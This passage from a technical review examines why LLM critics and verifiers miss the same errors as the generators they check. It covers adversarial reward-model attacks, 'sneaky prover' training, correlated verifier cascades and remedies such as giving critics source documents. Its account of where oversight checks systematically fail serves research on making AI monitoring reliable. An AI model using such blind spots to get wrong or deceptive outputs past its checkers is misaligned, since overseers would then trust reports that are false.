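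A model's preference for its own correct answers could still come from shared beliefs, because a critic that judges by solving the problem again will favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested how stable these beliefs were by hiding the first answer and asking the same model to answer again. The second attempt corrected only 8.3% of 1,503 wrong answers and made the same or a compatible error in 75.7%. Wording can't explain the repetition, because the model never saw its earlier answer. The study doesn't establish how much of the own-error effect comes from such persistent mistakes and how much from a familiar style.

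### Why stronger generators are harder to check

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested a larger grid of 15 models, which judged one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and others with 2 to 72 billion parameters. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers measured error detection only on problems that every generator had failed at least once in 64 attempts.

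Errors became harder to catch as generators improved. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The critic and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, so a shared mistake could account for some of that drop. But nearly all the critics showed the same trend, including those from other companies, which suggests that the stronger generators' errors were themselves harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators more often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible mistakes. Strong generators tended to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the critic had no contradiction to notice.

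Critics accepted fewer correct solutions on harder problems, but their detection of wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty. Critics often worked out their own answer to compare against, and on hard problems that answer was often wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of rejections of correct solutions contained such a mistake.

A more capable critic helps mainly on problems of medium difficulty, where critics' accuracy rose steadily with their own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the generator was strong, replacing a 7-billion-parameter critic with GPT-4o helped little. A generator that improves during adversarial training may therefore become harder to check even if it doesn't learn to deceive.

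The models in that study were modest even for 2025. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the best models of that year on 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, of which 780 were wrong. We calculate from the published averages that Gemini caught about 79% of the wrong steps, Claude 44% and the older Llama-3.3-70B 10%. Llama also accepted 98% of the correct steps, so it was approving almost everything. The mathematicians marked a step as wrong even if it followed correctly from an earlier mistake, so a critic that judged each step on its own merits would seem to miss some errors.

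Gemini's errors were apparently harder to find than those of the other two models. Gemini caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in theirs, and GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. If Gemini had been the only critic tested, its result would have been mistaken for own-error dependence. Claude's errors were the easiest to catch, even for Claude.

Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. For each solution, they compared the share of steps that the model got right, $s$, with the share that it judged correctly when checking its own work. If the model accepts a share $a$ of its correct steps and catches a share $c$ of its wrong ones, the second figure is

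$$s\,a + (1-s)\,c.$$

A critic that accepts everything has $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, so it scores exactly $s$. All three models scored above $s$ on most problems, so they rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a critic may not need to be as capable as the generator. The result shows that self-checking adds information, but each model was checking its own work, so we can't tell from it how a weaker critic would do.

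### Missing premises

Some kinds of error are harder to spot than others, whoever makes them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) altered sound explanations of moral judgements about everyday scenes, each with a picture, by removing a necessary premise, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did a similar task.

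| Planted error | People who noticed | Models' detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues suggest that missing premises are harder to find than contradictions or inventions because the reader has to notice something that isn't in the text. This matters in practice because missing premises were also the most common flaw in explanations that the models wrote without planted errors. The missing addition in the library problem from Kim and Lee's translator is the same sort of gap.

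A repeat test suggests that many of these misses are consistent. Park and colleagues gave a model each item five times. The model recognised contradictions every time, but missing premises in only 28.4% of attempts. If every missing premise had the same 28.4% chance of detection on each attempt, the model would have found about 81% of them at least once ($1 - 0.716^5 \approx 0.81$). It found only 42%. The model missed the other 58% in all five attempts, which makes them a blind spot in the sense used here rather than bad luck.

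How often the critics missed errors depended partly on the prompt. When asked generally to look for errors, they detected 31% of missing premises. A prompt that described the three types of error raised this to 79%, and both prompts led to false alarms on 20% of the sound explanations. A prompt specifically about missing premises raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The critics could therefore recognise many missing premises but didn't look for them unless prompted. The labels are also less certain in moral reasoning than in mathematics, because readers may reasonably think an unstated premise is too obvious to mention.

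### Different kinds of judge, the same errors

If critics miss the same errors because they work in the same way, a critic with a different design should miss different ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", Jev from the company TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity. These models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. Both they and three ordinary language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. Human ratings served as the correct answers.

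The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales. The three language models judged these 84 items, and 96.0% of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong rating. For Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%.

Rao and Callison-Burch used a more careful baseline than random choice. For each error, they measured how often the language model gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human rating. If a judge habitually marks good grammar one level too low, the baseline includes that habit. Independent errors would have matched Jev's 50.3% of the time and Decider's 47.9%, so harshness or leniency alone can't explain the overlap. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of Decider's.

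Some of these may not have been real errors. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with one another about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors, so some of the judges' shared verdicts may be defensible readings of the criteria. On every graded dataset, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings, much as people and Llama 405B disagreed over Adv-RM's attacks. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case every judge would make the same mistake because it lacked the same information. Similar training data could also be responsible, and the study can't separate the two causes.

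### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

A model acting as a critic can sometimes recognise facts that it cannot state as a generator. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. After each pass through the training data, the study tested whether a model could state a fact and whether it could tell the true version from a false one. Every model learned to recognise facts before it could state them. For a time, a model could be well above chance at judging answers that it almost never produced itself. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to recognise the earlier ones also faded more slowly than the ability to state them.

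Davidson and colleagues then tested commercial models on real closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 stated 45% of the facts correctly but was 73% accurate when judging true and false versions of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 65% and 83%.

These gaps look larger than they are, because guessing gives 50% on a true-or-false question and almost nothing on an open one. A model that knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses on the rest would judge correctly with probability

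$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k).$$

With $k = 0.45$ this is about 73%, and with $k = 0.65$ it is about 83%, which matches the results for both models. On these averages, neither model recognised more facts than it could state. The models sometimes declined to state a fact but never declined to judge one, which lowers only their score for stating facts.

The averages combine facts that a model knows well with facts it hardly knows, and critics can have a real advantage on the facts in between. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. If it had known those scores and guessed on the rest, it would have got 75% of the true-or-false questions right. Instead it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the false ones, an average of 84%. Together with the results on invented facts, this is good evidence that a model can catch some errors as a critic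 that it would make as a generator. The advantage seems to be largest for facts that the training data covered moderately well.

The same experiments also showed that critics tend to accept outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact in the training data with a new version, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one, because nothing in the new data indicated that it was no longer true. Commercial models showed a weaker form of this with pop charts. They were more likely to reject a random top-ten song than one that had held the given chart position a week earlier or later. A critic may therefore accept a generator's outdated answer even when it would give the current answer itself.

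GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash also accepted the same falsehoods more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The overlap was 3.0% of the false share-index values, 3.3 times the expected rate, and 17.2% of the false basketball scores, 2.3 times the expected rate. Some false values may be harder for any model to reject, and a comparison of two models can't separate that from a shared mistake.

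## Why adversarial training can leave shared errors untouched

Training a critic on the errors it misses can correct the blind spots it shares with a generator only if the design labels those errors as errors and the training update can use the labels. In each of the five main loops, some kinds of error never meet both conditions, however many rounds the training runs.

### What each loop cannot teach its critic

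| Method | Errors that teach the critic nothing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Text that both reward models overrate | Concession in the paper |
| Hallucination Self-Play | Fabrications that the detector misses in all ten judgements | Inference from the reward and data filter |
| Hallucination Self-Play | Fabrications that contain the known answer and no new name | Inference from the two gates |
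| SPC | Errors from which the solver sometimes recovers | Inference from the solver test |
| RLAC | Errors that the critic never names | Inference from the rewards |
| Prover-verifier games | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer | Inference from the labels |

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss bad responses if every reward model rates them highly. The reward steers the generator away from these responses because it heavily penalizes a high score from the second model. The attack can therefore stop working because the two models no longer disagree, even if both still overrate the same responses. Retraining might also reinforce a shared bias, because the preferred response in each new pair has to score above average on the model under attack. If both models overrate flattery, flattering responses are more likely to become the preferred ones.

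The design also affects how to interpret the finding that attacks on one reward model seldom fooled another. The attacks on the other two models used Llama-Nemotron 70B as the second reward model, so training rewarded the generator most for text that Llama-Nemotron rated badly. Those attacks were therefore very unlikely to fool Llama-Nemotron, even if the three models share many errors.

Hallucination Self-Play gives no reward for a fabrication that the detector misses in all ten attempts, and excludes it from the detector's training data. This is a sensible precaution, since the verdicts alone can't distinguish such a fabrication from a supported answer. Including it would probably change little anyway, because the advantages are all zero when every attempt gives the wrong verdict.

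The gates exclude other fabrications that the detector could have learned from. In the thallium example, the answer "Crookes, who learned of thallium from Lamy, died in 1919" contradicts the passages. But it contains the known answer and adds no new name, so it passes neither gate. A response that states a false relation between people in the document can earn a reward only if it also omits the known answer or adds a new name.

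The detector's examples of good answers may do more harm than these omissions. The base model writes them, and Yang and colleagues keep those that match the known answer. They acknowledge that some errors remain and consider the noise acceptable. But an answer can give the right year and still add an unsupported detail, such as a long illness. The detector, which began as a copy of the base model, then learns to accept one of that model's accidental errors.

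SPC excludes errors from which the solver recovers. It also excludes problems that the solver finds hard, because the solver must usually succeed from the original step. The solver presumably makes most of its natural mistakes on those problems. Chen and colleagues also get no training pair from an error that the critic misses in all four attempts, though their version without pairs could still learn from such an error by making the wrong verdicts less probable.

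In RLAC, the validator checks only the claims that the critic disputes, so a kind of error that the critic never names produces no training examples. The critic also gets the same reward for exposing an obvious error as an obscure one, so it has little incentive to look for obscure errors while obvious ones remain.

This seems to have done little harm in Wu and colleagues' biography experiments. The rival method, which checked every fact and so could not overlook an error in this way, left slightly more wrong facts. But both methods relied on the same fact-checker, so the comparison does not cover errors that the fact-checker itself accepts.

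The prover-verifier games can correct an error that the critic always accepts, provided that a prover writes it. The known answer labels every solution, and the critic trains on pairs of labelled solutions instead of on its own attempts at a verdict. If $s_{\text{wrong}}$ and $s_{\text{right}}$ are the critic's scores for the two solutions in a pair, the pairwise loss pushes them apart with a strength of

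$$\sigma(s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}).$$

The size of the correction is 0.95 if the wrong solution scores 3 points higher than the right one, and 0.05 if it scores 3 points lower. The critic therefore receives the strongest correction when it most confidently prefers the wrong solution.

A critic can fail to learn even from usable labels. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a critic as large as the generator did not become more robust, although it had the same kind of labels as the smaller critics. The labels can even strengthen a blind spot, because the critic learns from them to score solutions with bad reasoning but right answers above solutions with wrong answers.

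### How errors survive repeated checks

Checking each answer several times and keeping it only if it passes every check can catch more errors, but how many more depends on whether the same errors keep passing. Suppose a critic accepts 20% of errors on a single check. If each error has a 20% chance of passing each check, independently, then $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, or 0.032%, of errors survive five checks. If one error in five always passes and the critic always catches the rest, 20% survive any number of checks. Testing the critic once on each error would show an acceptance rate of about 20% in both cases.

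Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, provides a model for the cases in between. Each error has its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check, and repeated checks of that error are independent given $\alpha$. The share of errors that survive $k$ checks is then the average of $\alpha^k$ over all the generator's errors. If correct answers always pass, and a share $p_0$ of the answers is correct to begin with, the share of correct answers among those that pass every check is

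$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]}.$$

In Han's example, half the answers are correct and the critic accepts 30% of errors on average. The table compares independent checks with checks in which two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers among those accepted, if independent | If correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
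| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

After five checks, assuming independence makes the failure rate look about 20 times lower than it is, because each check removes the easier errors and leaves the harder ones. In the correlated case, the first check misses 30% of the errors, the second misses 51% of those that remain, and the fifth misses 74%. These figures are calculated from the model, so they show how much a moderate correlation could matter, not how a particular critic behaves.

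More checks cannot catch errors that fall in a true blind spot. If 20% of errors always pass, $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]$ cannot fall below 0.2. If half the answers are correct at the start, $r_k$ cannot exceed $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2)$, or about 83%, so at least one in six accepted answers will be wrong.

Additional checks can even make the result worse if the critic sometimes rejects correct answers. Han gives an example in which the critic accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of errors on average, so the first check helps. But the critic almost always accepts a few of the correct answers and a somewhat larger share of the errors. Repeated checking eventually removes correct answers faster than errors, so the share of correct answers among those accepted falls towards zero.

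Two verdicts on each error in a sample are enough to estimate the correlation. Estimating the size of a blind spot is harder, because an error that passes 99% of the time is hard to tell from one that always passes unless the critic judges it many times. Han also argues that the sample must consist of the generator's own errors, since a critic can do well on random errors and still accept the ones its generator tends to make. Yang and colleagues already collect ten verdicts on each fabrication, but doing the same for natural errors would be more informative about blind spots in ordinary use.

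### A possible floor under further training

Undetected errors might also limit how much a generator can improve. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied a loop simpler than the adversarial ones, in which only the generator learns. A cheap model answers each question, a fixed critic accepts or rejects the answer, and a stronger model replaces the rejected answers. The cheap model then trains on the replacements.

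Let $q$ be the share of the cheap model's answers that are wrong, and $\beta$ the share of those wrong answers that the critic accepts. Suppose 40 answers out of 100 are wrong and the critic accepts 12 of them, so $q_0 = 0.4$ and $\beta_0 = 0.3$. Training can correct the 28 errors that the critic rejects, but no training example shows that the other 12 are wrong. If correcting the 28 has no effect on the 12, users will go on receiving 12 wrong answers per 100. Rajput and colleagues conjecture that, in this case, the error rate that users see will settle at

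$$\varepsilon_\infty \approx q_0\beta_0.$$

By then the critic would accept every remaining error, so any measure of quality based on its verdicts would look perfect.

In practice, correcting one error often helps with others. In their mathematical model, removing one detected error also removes $\gamma$ undetected errors on average, which lowers the floor to

$$\varepsilon_\infty = q_0\beta_0 - \gamma\,q_0(1-\beta_0).$$

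With $\gamma = 0.25$, correcting the 28 detected errors would also remove 7 of the 12 undetected ones and leave 5. The proof covers only this simplified setting, which assumes that the critic's blind spot never changes and that the stronger model's own errors become negligible.

Rajput and colleagues tested the conjecture on an artificial classification task, using a small statistical model and a critic with a deliberate blind spot. At the start, the model was wrong 43.8% of the time and the critic accepted 76.4% of its errors, so if training corrected only the errors the critic caught, the error rate was predicted to fall no lower than 33%. After eight rounds, the error rate that users would see was about 25%, compared with zero when the critic was perfect.

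The critic's blind spot only slightly impaired the model's learning. Before any filtering, the model was wrong 30.4% of the time after training with the flawed critic and 28.3% after training with a perfect critic that used the same rule for choosing examples, a difference of about 2 points. Most of the harm came from the flawed critic's failure to catch the remaining errors.

The floor remains a conjecture for real language models. Rajput and colleagues trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the stronger models' corrections, and the training made them worse. In a single run with the larger model on grade-school mathematics, between 14% and 32% of the answers that reached users were wrong, while the verdicts of the critic, GPT-4o mini, implied an error rate of about 3%. This is good evidence that quality can decline without the critic's verdicts revealing it. Because the training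 failed, the result can't show where a successful training loop would level off.

Before any training, GPT-4o mini's blind spot was larger for a stronger model. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The floor doesn't necessarily rise with the blind spot, because it depends on $q\beta$ and a stronger model makes fewer errors.

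An adversarial loop also retrains the critic, so it can reduce the lowest error rate that training can reach if it correctly labels the errors the critic misses. It can also increase the error rate if it treats every accepted answer as a good example. When Rajput and colleagues added accepted answers to the training data in their artificial task, the final error rate was about 30% instead of 25%. RLAC has a similar risk because it trains the generator to produce responses that withstand the critic's objections.

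### When judging fails for the same reason as writing

Some shared errors arise because neither model could have learned the truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a relation between a model's errors in writing and its errors in judging whether a response is valid. For a prompt $c$, let $V_c$ be the set of valid responses and $E_c$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. Then

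$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is its error rate on a test in which half the responses are valid ones from the training distribution and half are wrong ones drawn uniformly at random for each prompt. The test classifies a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/\min_c |E_c|$, so the model uses no separate judging ability.

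The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors. The term $\delta$ measures calibration at a probability threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's own responses exceed that threshold and how often responses from the training distribution do. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small.

For a question about someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 25% of the test responses, its rate of wrong answers must be at least $0.5 - 2/364 - \delta$, or about 49% minus $\delta$. But a model that judges every test response correctly might still write wrong ones, because the lower bound is then below zero and rules out no error rate.

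The bound applies only weakly to the generators in these adversarial loops. All of them had further training after pretraining, which can make $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, whose calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after reinforcement learning. The test also uses random errors, while an adversarial generator searches for the errors its critic is most likely to accept.

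The inequality also doesn't directly cover a separate critic, because the classifier in the proof is the generator's own probability. Another result in the same paper is more relevant because it holds for any learning algorithm. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern can predict. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should answer at least about 20% of birthday questions wrongly. This is because the share of facts that appear once estimates how often people will ask about facts that never appear. A critic trained on the same data would therefore also have to guess at the missing birthdays, however many rounds it played against the generator, unless it had other data or a way to look them up.

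Models of the same design can also share errors even when the data are sufficient. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "out of", it can't use the "she" or "he" that began the sentence, so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". A second trigram model used as a critic would also be limited to the previous two words, so it couldn't reliably catch the error.

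Reasoning in writing before answering can remove such a limit. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word first and counted correctly. A critic that reasons in writing might therefore catch an error that the generator makes when it answers immediately, even if both learned from similar data.

The assumption of error-free data leaves out another likely source of shared errors, which is misconceptions in the training text. A generator and critic trained repeatedly on the same false statement may both learn to treat it as true.

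### Deliberate and accidental errors

Hallucination Self-Play, SPC and the sneaky prover produce errors on purpose, while an ordinary chat model makes them by accident. A model told to give a wrong date may well have learned the right one, and a critic that has also learned the right date can then spot the error. But if a model gives a wrong date because that is the date it learned, a critic that learned the same date has no basis for flagging it. Training on deliberate errors may therefore fail to correct false information that both models have learned.

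However, critics also miss errors they can recognise. In the study of moral explanations, critics found far more missing premises once the prompt described the types of error. Han cites similar evidence from Tsui, who tested 14 open models in 2025. On average, the models missed 64.5% of the errors in their own output but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. Practice on deliberate errors could plausibly help with such lapses, because the critic already has the knowledge it needs.

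The results on natural errors are mixed. Self-play raised the detector's recall on RAGTruth, but SPC's critic ended up catching fewer of the errors in DeltaBench's long solutions. The Sudoku model trained on injected errors missed most natural ones.

Kirchner and colleagues provide some further evidence from mathematics. They gave each round's critic equal numbers of right and wrong solutions by that round's helpful prover, and had it choose the one it rated highest. The wrong solutions were failed attempts to be correct, so they were closer to accidental errors than the sneaky prover's solutions were. The critic chose a correct solution more often in later rounds. But the helpful prover had also changed between rounds, so its mistakes may have become easier to spot. Testing every critic on one fixed set of solutions would show how much the critic had improved. Even that test could not attribute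 the improvement to the deliberate errors alone, because these critics also trained on the generator's ordinary mistakes.

None of these experiments separates the natural errors that the critic missed every time before training from those it missed only sometimes. If training helps only with errors the critic already caught occasionally, average recall can rise even though the critic still misses all the errors it always missed. Researchers could test this by having the critic judge each natural error in their existing labelled test sets many times, both before and after training.

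## What gives a critic information that the generator lacks

If nothing in the loop identifies an error, more rounds of training or checking do little to correct it. A critic may still catch the error if given new information, such as the source document or the result of a calculation. That information has to be reliable. In RLAC, the critic's objections stopped helping once random labels replaced the validator's verdicts.

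| Remedy | What the critic gains | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source document | The evidence behind the answer | Longer input | Errors in the source itself |
| Fresh conversation | Distance from the generator's reasoning | One more review | Errors the model makes every time |
| Different model | Other training and abilities | One more review, more false alarms | Errors that both models learned |
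| Second model's surprise | A second estimate of how likely the answer is | One pass over the answer | Errors that both models find likely |
| Tools | Results computed outside the models | Building the tools | Claims no tool can test, misread results |
| User feedback | What went wrong in actual use | Sorting the complaints | Errors users don't notice |

### Showing the critic the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) takes an example from RAGTruth in which a system was asked what people usually pay to build a second floor onto a house. The system had three passages to work from but replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A critic that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. The reply looks fine by itself because declining to guess is often right. When the same critic also saw the passages, it flagged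 the reply, because one of them gives a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. The generator had been given the same passages and misread them, so the critic caught the error without any information that the generator lacked.

Kumar and colleagues tested three critics on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, with and without the source documents. Balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. The best critic without the documents scored about 19 points lower than the worst critic with them, even though the most expensive critic, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

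Much of the benefit of giving critics the source came from fewer false alarms. On RAGTruth, critics without the source flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors. This over-flagging also makes it hard to measure how many more errors critics find with the source. When a small model judged whether each complaint identified a marked error, the source raised recall from 65% to 91%. There was no gain under a stricter rule that only compared quoted words, because a critic that quotes most of an answer will usually quote the error too.

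The critic can catch most errors without seeing the whole source. When it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, its recall was 90.8%, compared with 92.7% for the full source, though false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false alarms to 2.88 and lowered recall by half a percentage point. These recall figures use the more lenient rule, and each comes from a single run.

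Other material can make a critic less accurate, even when it looks helpful. On news summaries, the critic's balanced accuracy was 76.9% when it had the article, but 61.8% when it also had a good summary written by a person. The critic apparently relied on this reference summary and rejected true sentences that the summary left out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer worked better than the source text (91.9% against 85.2%).

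Kumar and colleagues also had a generator revise its answers in response to the critic. They used prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The table gives the share of 1,664 requirements that the responses met.

| Feedback | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| Critic saw only the response | 70% |
| Instruction to revise, no feedback | 87% |
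| Critic also saw the requirements | 88% |
| Program's exact list of failures | 90% |

Feedback from the critic that saw only the response led the generator to meet 90 requirements it had missed, but also to break 331 it had already met. Hiding the whole task is an extreme test, but in a smaller experiment, a critic that saw the user's request without the formatting requirements still lowered the share by 8 points.

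The harm was less clear on questions answered from a supplied text. Accuracy fell from 77% to 73% when the critic lacked that text, but simply telling the generator to revise lowered it to 74%, so revising itself may have caused most of the drop. When the critic had the text, feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash left accuracy about where it started, while feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by about 16 points. The critic therefore needed both good evidence and the ability to use it well.

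Even with the source, balanced accuracy was below 80%, which means many verdicts were wrong. The source also helped very little with summaries of long documents, raising balanced accuracy from 68.9% to 70.0%.

### A fresh conversation or a different model

The same information may look different to a critic that did not write the answer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and plant five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new one. Three other models also reviewed them.

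Reviewing in a new conversation made little difference. The average F1 was 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original conversation, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Asking for a second review in the original conversation lowered F1 to 21.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly better than Claude's score in a new conversation, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%.

Song also compared which errors the reviews found, using Jaccard overlap, the number of errors that both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found:

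$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In one pair of reviews, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the 85 errors that at least one of them found, an overlap of 41%. Across all pairs of sessions, the average overlap was 52.2% between two new Claude conversations, 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Jaccard overlap depends heavily on how many errors each critic finds, so a low overlap doesn't show that different models make nearly independent mistakes. Suppose one critic finds 80 out of 100 errors and another finds 20 of those same 80. Their overlap is only 25%, yet the second critic finds nothing new. Two independent critics that each find 80% of the errors would share 64 of the 96 they find between them, an overlap of 67%. Gemini's overlap with Claude may be low partly because Gemini found fewer errors.

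A better test is to compare the overlap with what we would expect if the two models found errors independently. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, so we would expect them to have about $56 \times 64/150 \approx 24$ in common and to both miss about 54. They actually had 35 in common and both missed 65. This shows that a second model will catch fewer of the errors the first one missed than its own detection rate suggests. It doesn't prove that the two share false beliefs, because some errors may be hard for any model to find.

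Adding GPT-5.4 as a second reviewer still helped. One review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. However, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4%, which was not significantly less than the 56.6% that the mixed pair found on the same material. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different from Claude. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total only to 58.0%.

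The mixed pair's 56.7% also calls for caution because it was the best of several combinations of runs, the lowest of which scored 44.7%. Many of the Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, and the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions, so Claude may have received too little credit. Song counted reviews but did not record the cost of most of them. When Song repeated the comparison with published results from another benchmark, the mixed pair was only 0.5 points ahead, well within the margin of error.

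A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. By a rough keyword count, 9% of the other models' false alarms came from such gaps. In most of these, the reviewer claimed a real feature or tool did not exist.

### Does a critic from another family help?

Jin and colleagues tested six critics, and all of them were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. This is a good reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own answers. It is also the best evidence for the common advice that the critic should come from a different model family, but it gives less guidance on which other model to choose.

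A model from another company tends to share fewer errors with the generator. Kim and colleagues found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. But pairs of more accurate models also had more correlated errors, so choosing a stronger critic may cancel some of the benefit of using another company's model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

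*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested the advice more directly, by comparing critics on the same pairs of responses. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. For $n$ judgements with the same correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judgements is

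$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Six critics with a correlation of 0.42 are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, close to the paper's estimate of 1.88 for six leading models. Adding five open-weight models raised the estimate to 3.83, because models shared fewer errors across the two groups than within each group. But greater independence did not always make the majority vote more accurate, since a weaker critic can make different mistakes simply by making more of them.

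Even a critic that is a different kind of model from the generator may add little, since Rao and Callison-Burch found only small gains from combining decision models with ordinary language models.

The advice is therefore right to warn against self-checking, but among leading models, having different developers is a poor guide to whether a critic is independent of the generator. Developers can learn more by counting how many of the errors the current critic missed are caught by each candidate, and how many good answers each candidate wrongly flags.

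### Disagreement as a warning sign

A second model can also help without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the generator's answer and measure how improbable it finds each token. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the signal is

$$\text{surprise} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{critic}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

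For a one-token answer, the surprise is one divided by the probability the critic gives that answer. Suppose the question is when the United States entered the Second World War, and the generator confidently gives 1942 instead of 1941. If the critic gives "1942" a probability of 0.02, the surprise is 50. If the probability is 0.5, the surprise is only 2. This check needs no labeled answers, and it takes little compute because the critic doesn't have to write anything.

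The table gives the average AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher signal than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. The uncertainty columns use entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

| Task | Generator's uncertainty | Critic's surprise | Critic's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exams | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
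| Trivia with a passage | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| Trivia without a passage | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

The critic's surprise helped most on multiple-choice exams, where a generator can be confident and wrong. On trivia it was worse than the generator's own uncertainty, which takes almost no compute to measure. In a check that takes more compute, the critic answers the question itself and a program compares the two answers. This check reached 0.898 on mathematics. All the models were small, with 0.27 billion to 8 billion parameters.

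The signal depends on the critic not sharing the generator's mistake, so there is no warning if both models would answer 1942. For one pair of models on the exams, average surprise was about nine times higher when only the generator was wrong than in the other cases, including those where both models were wrong.

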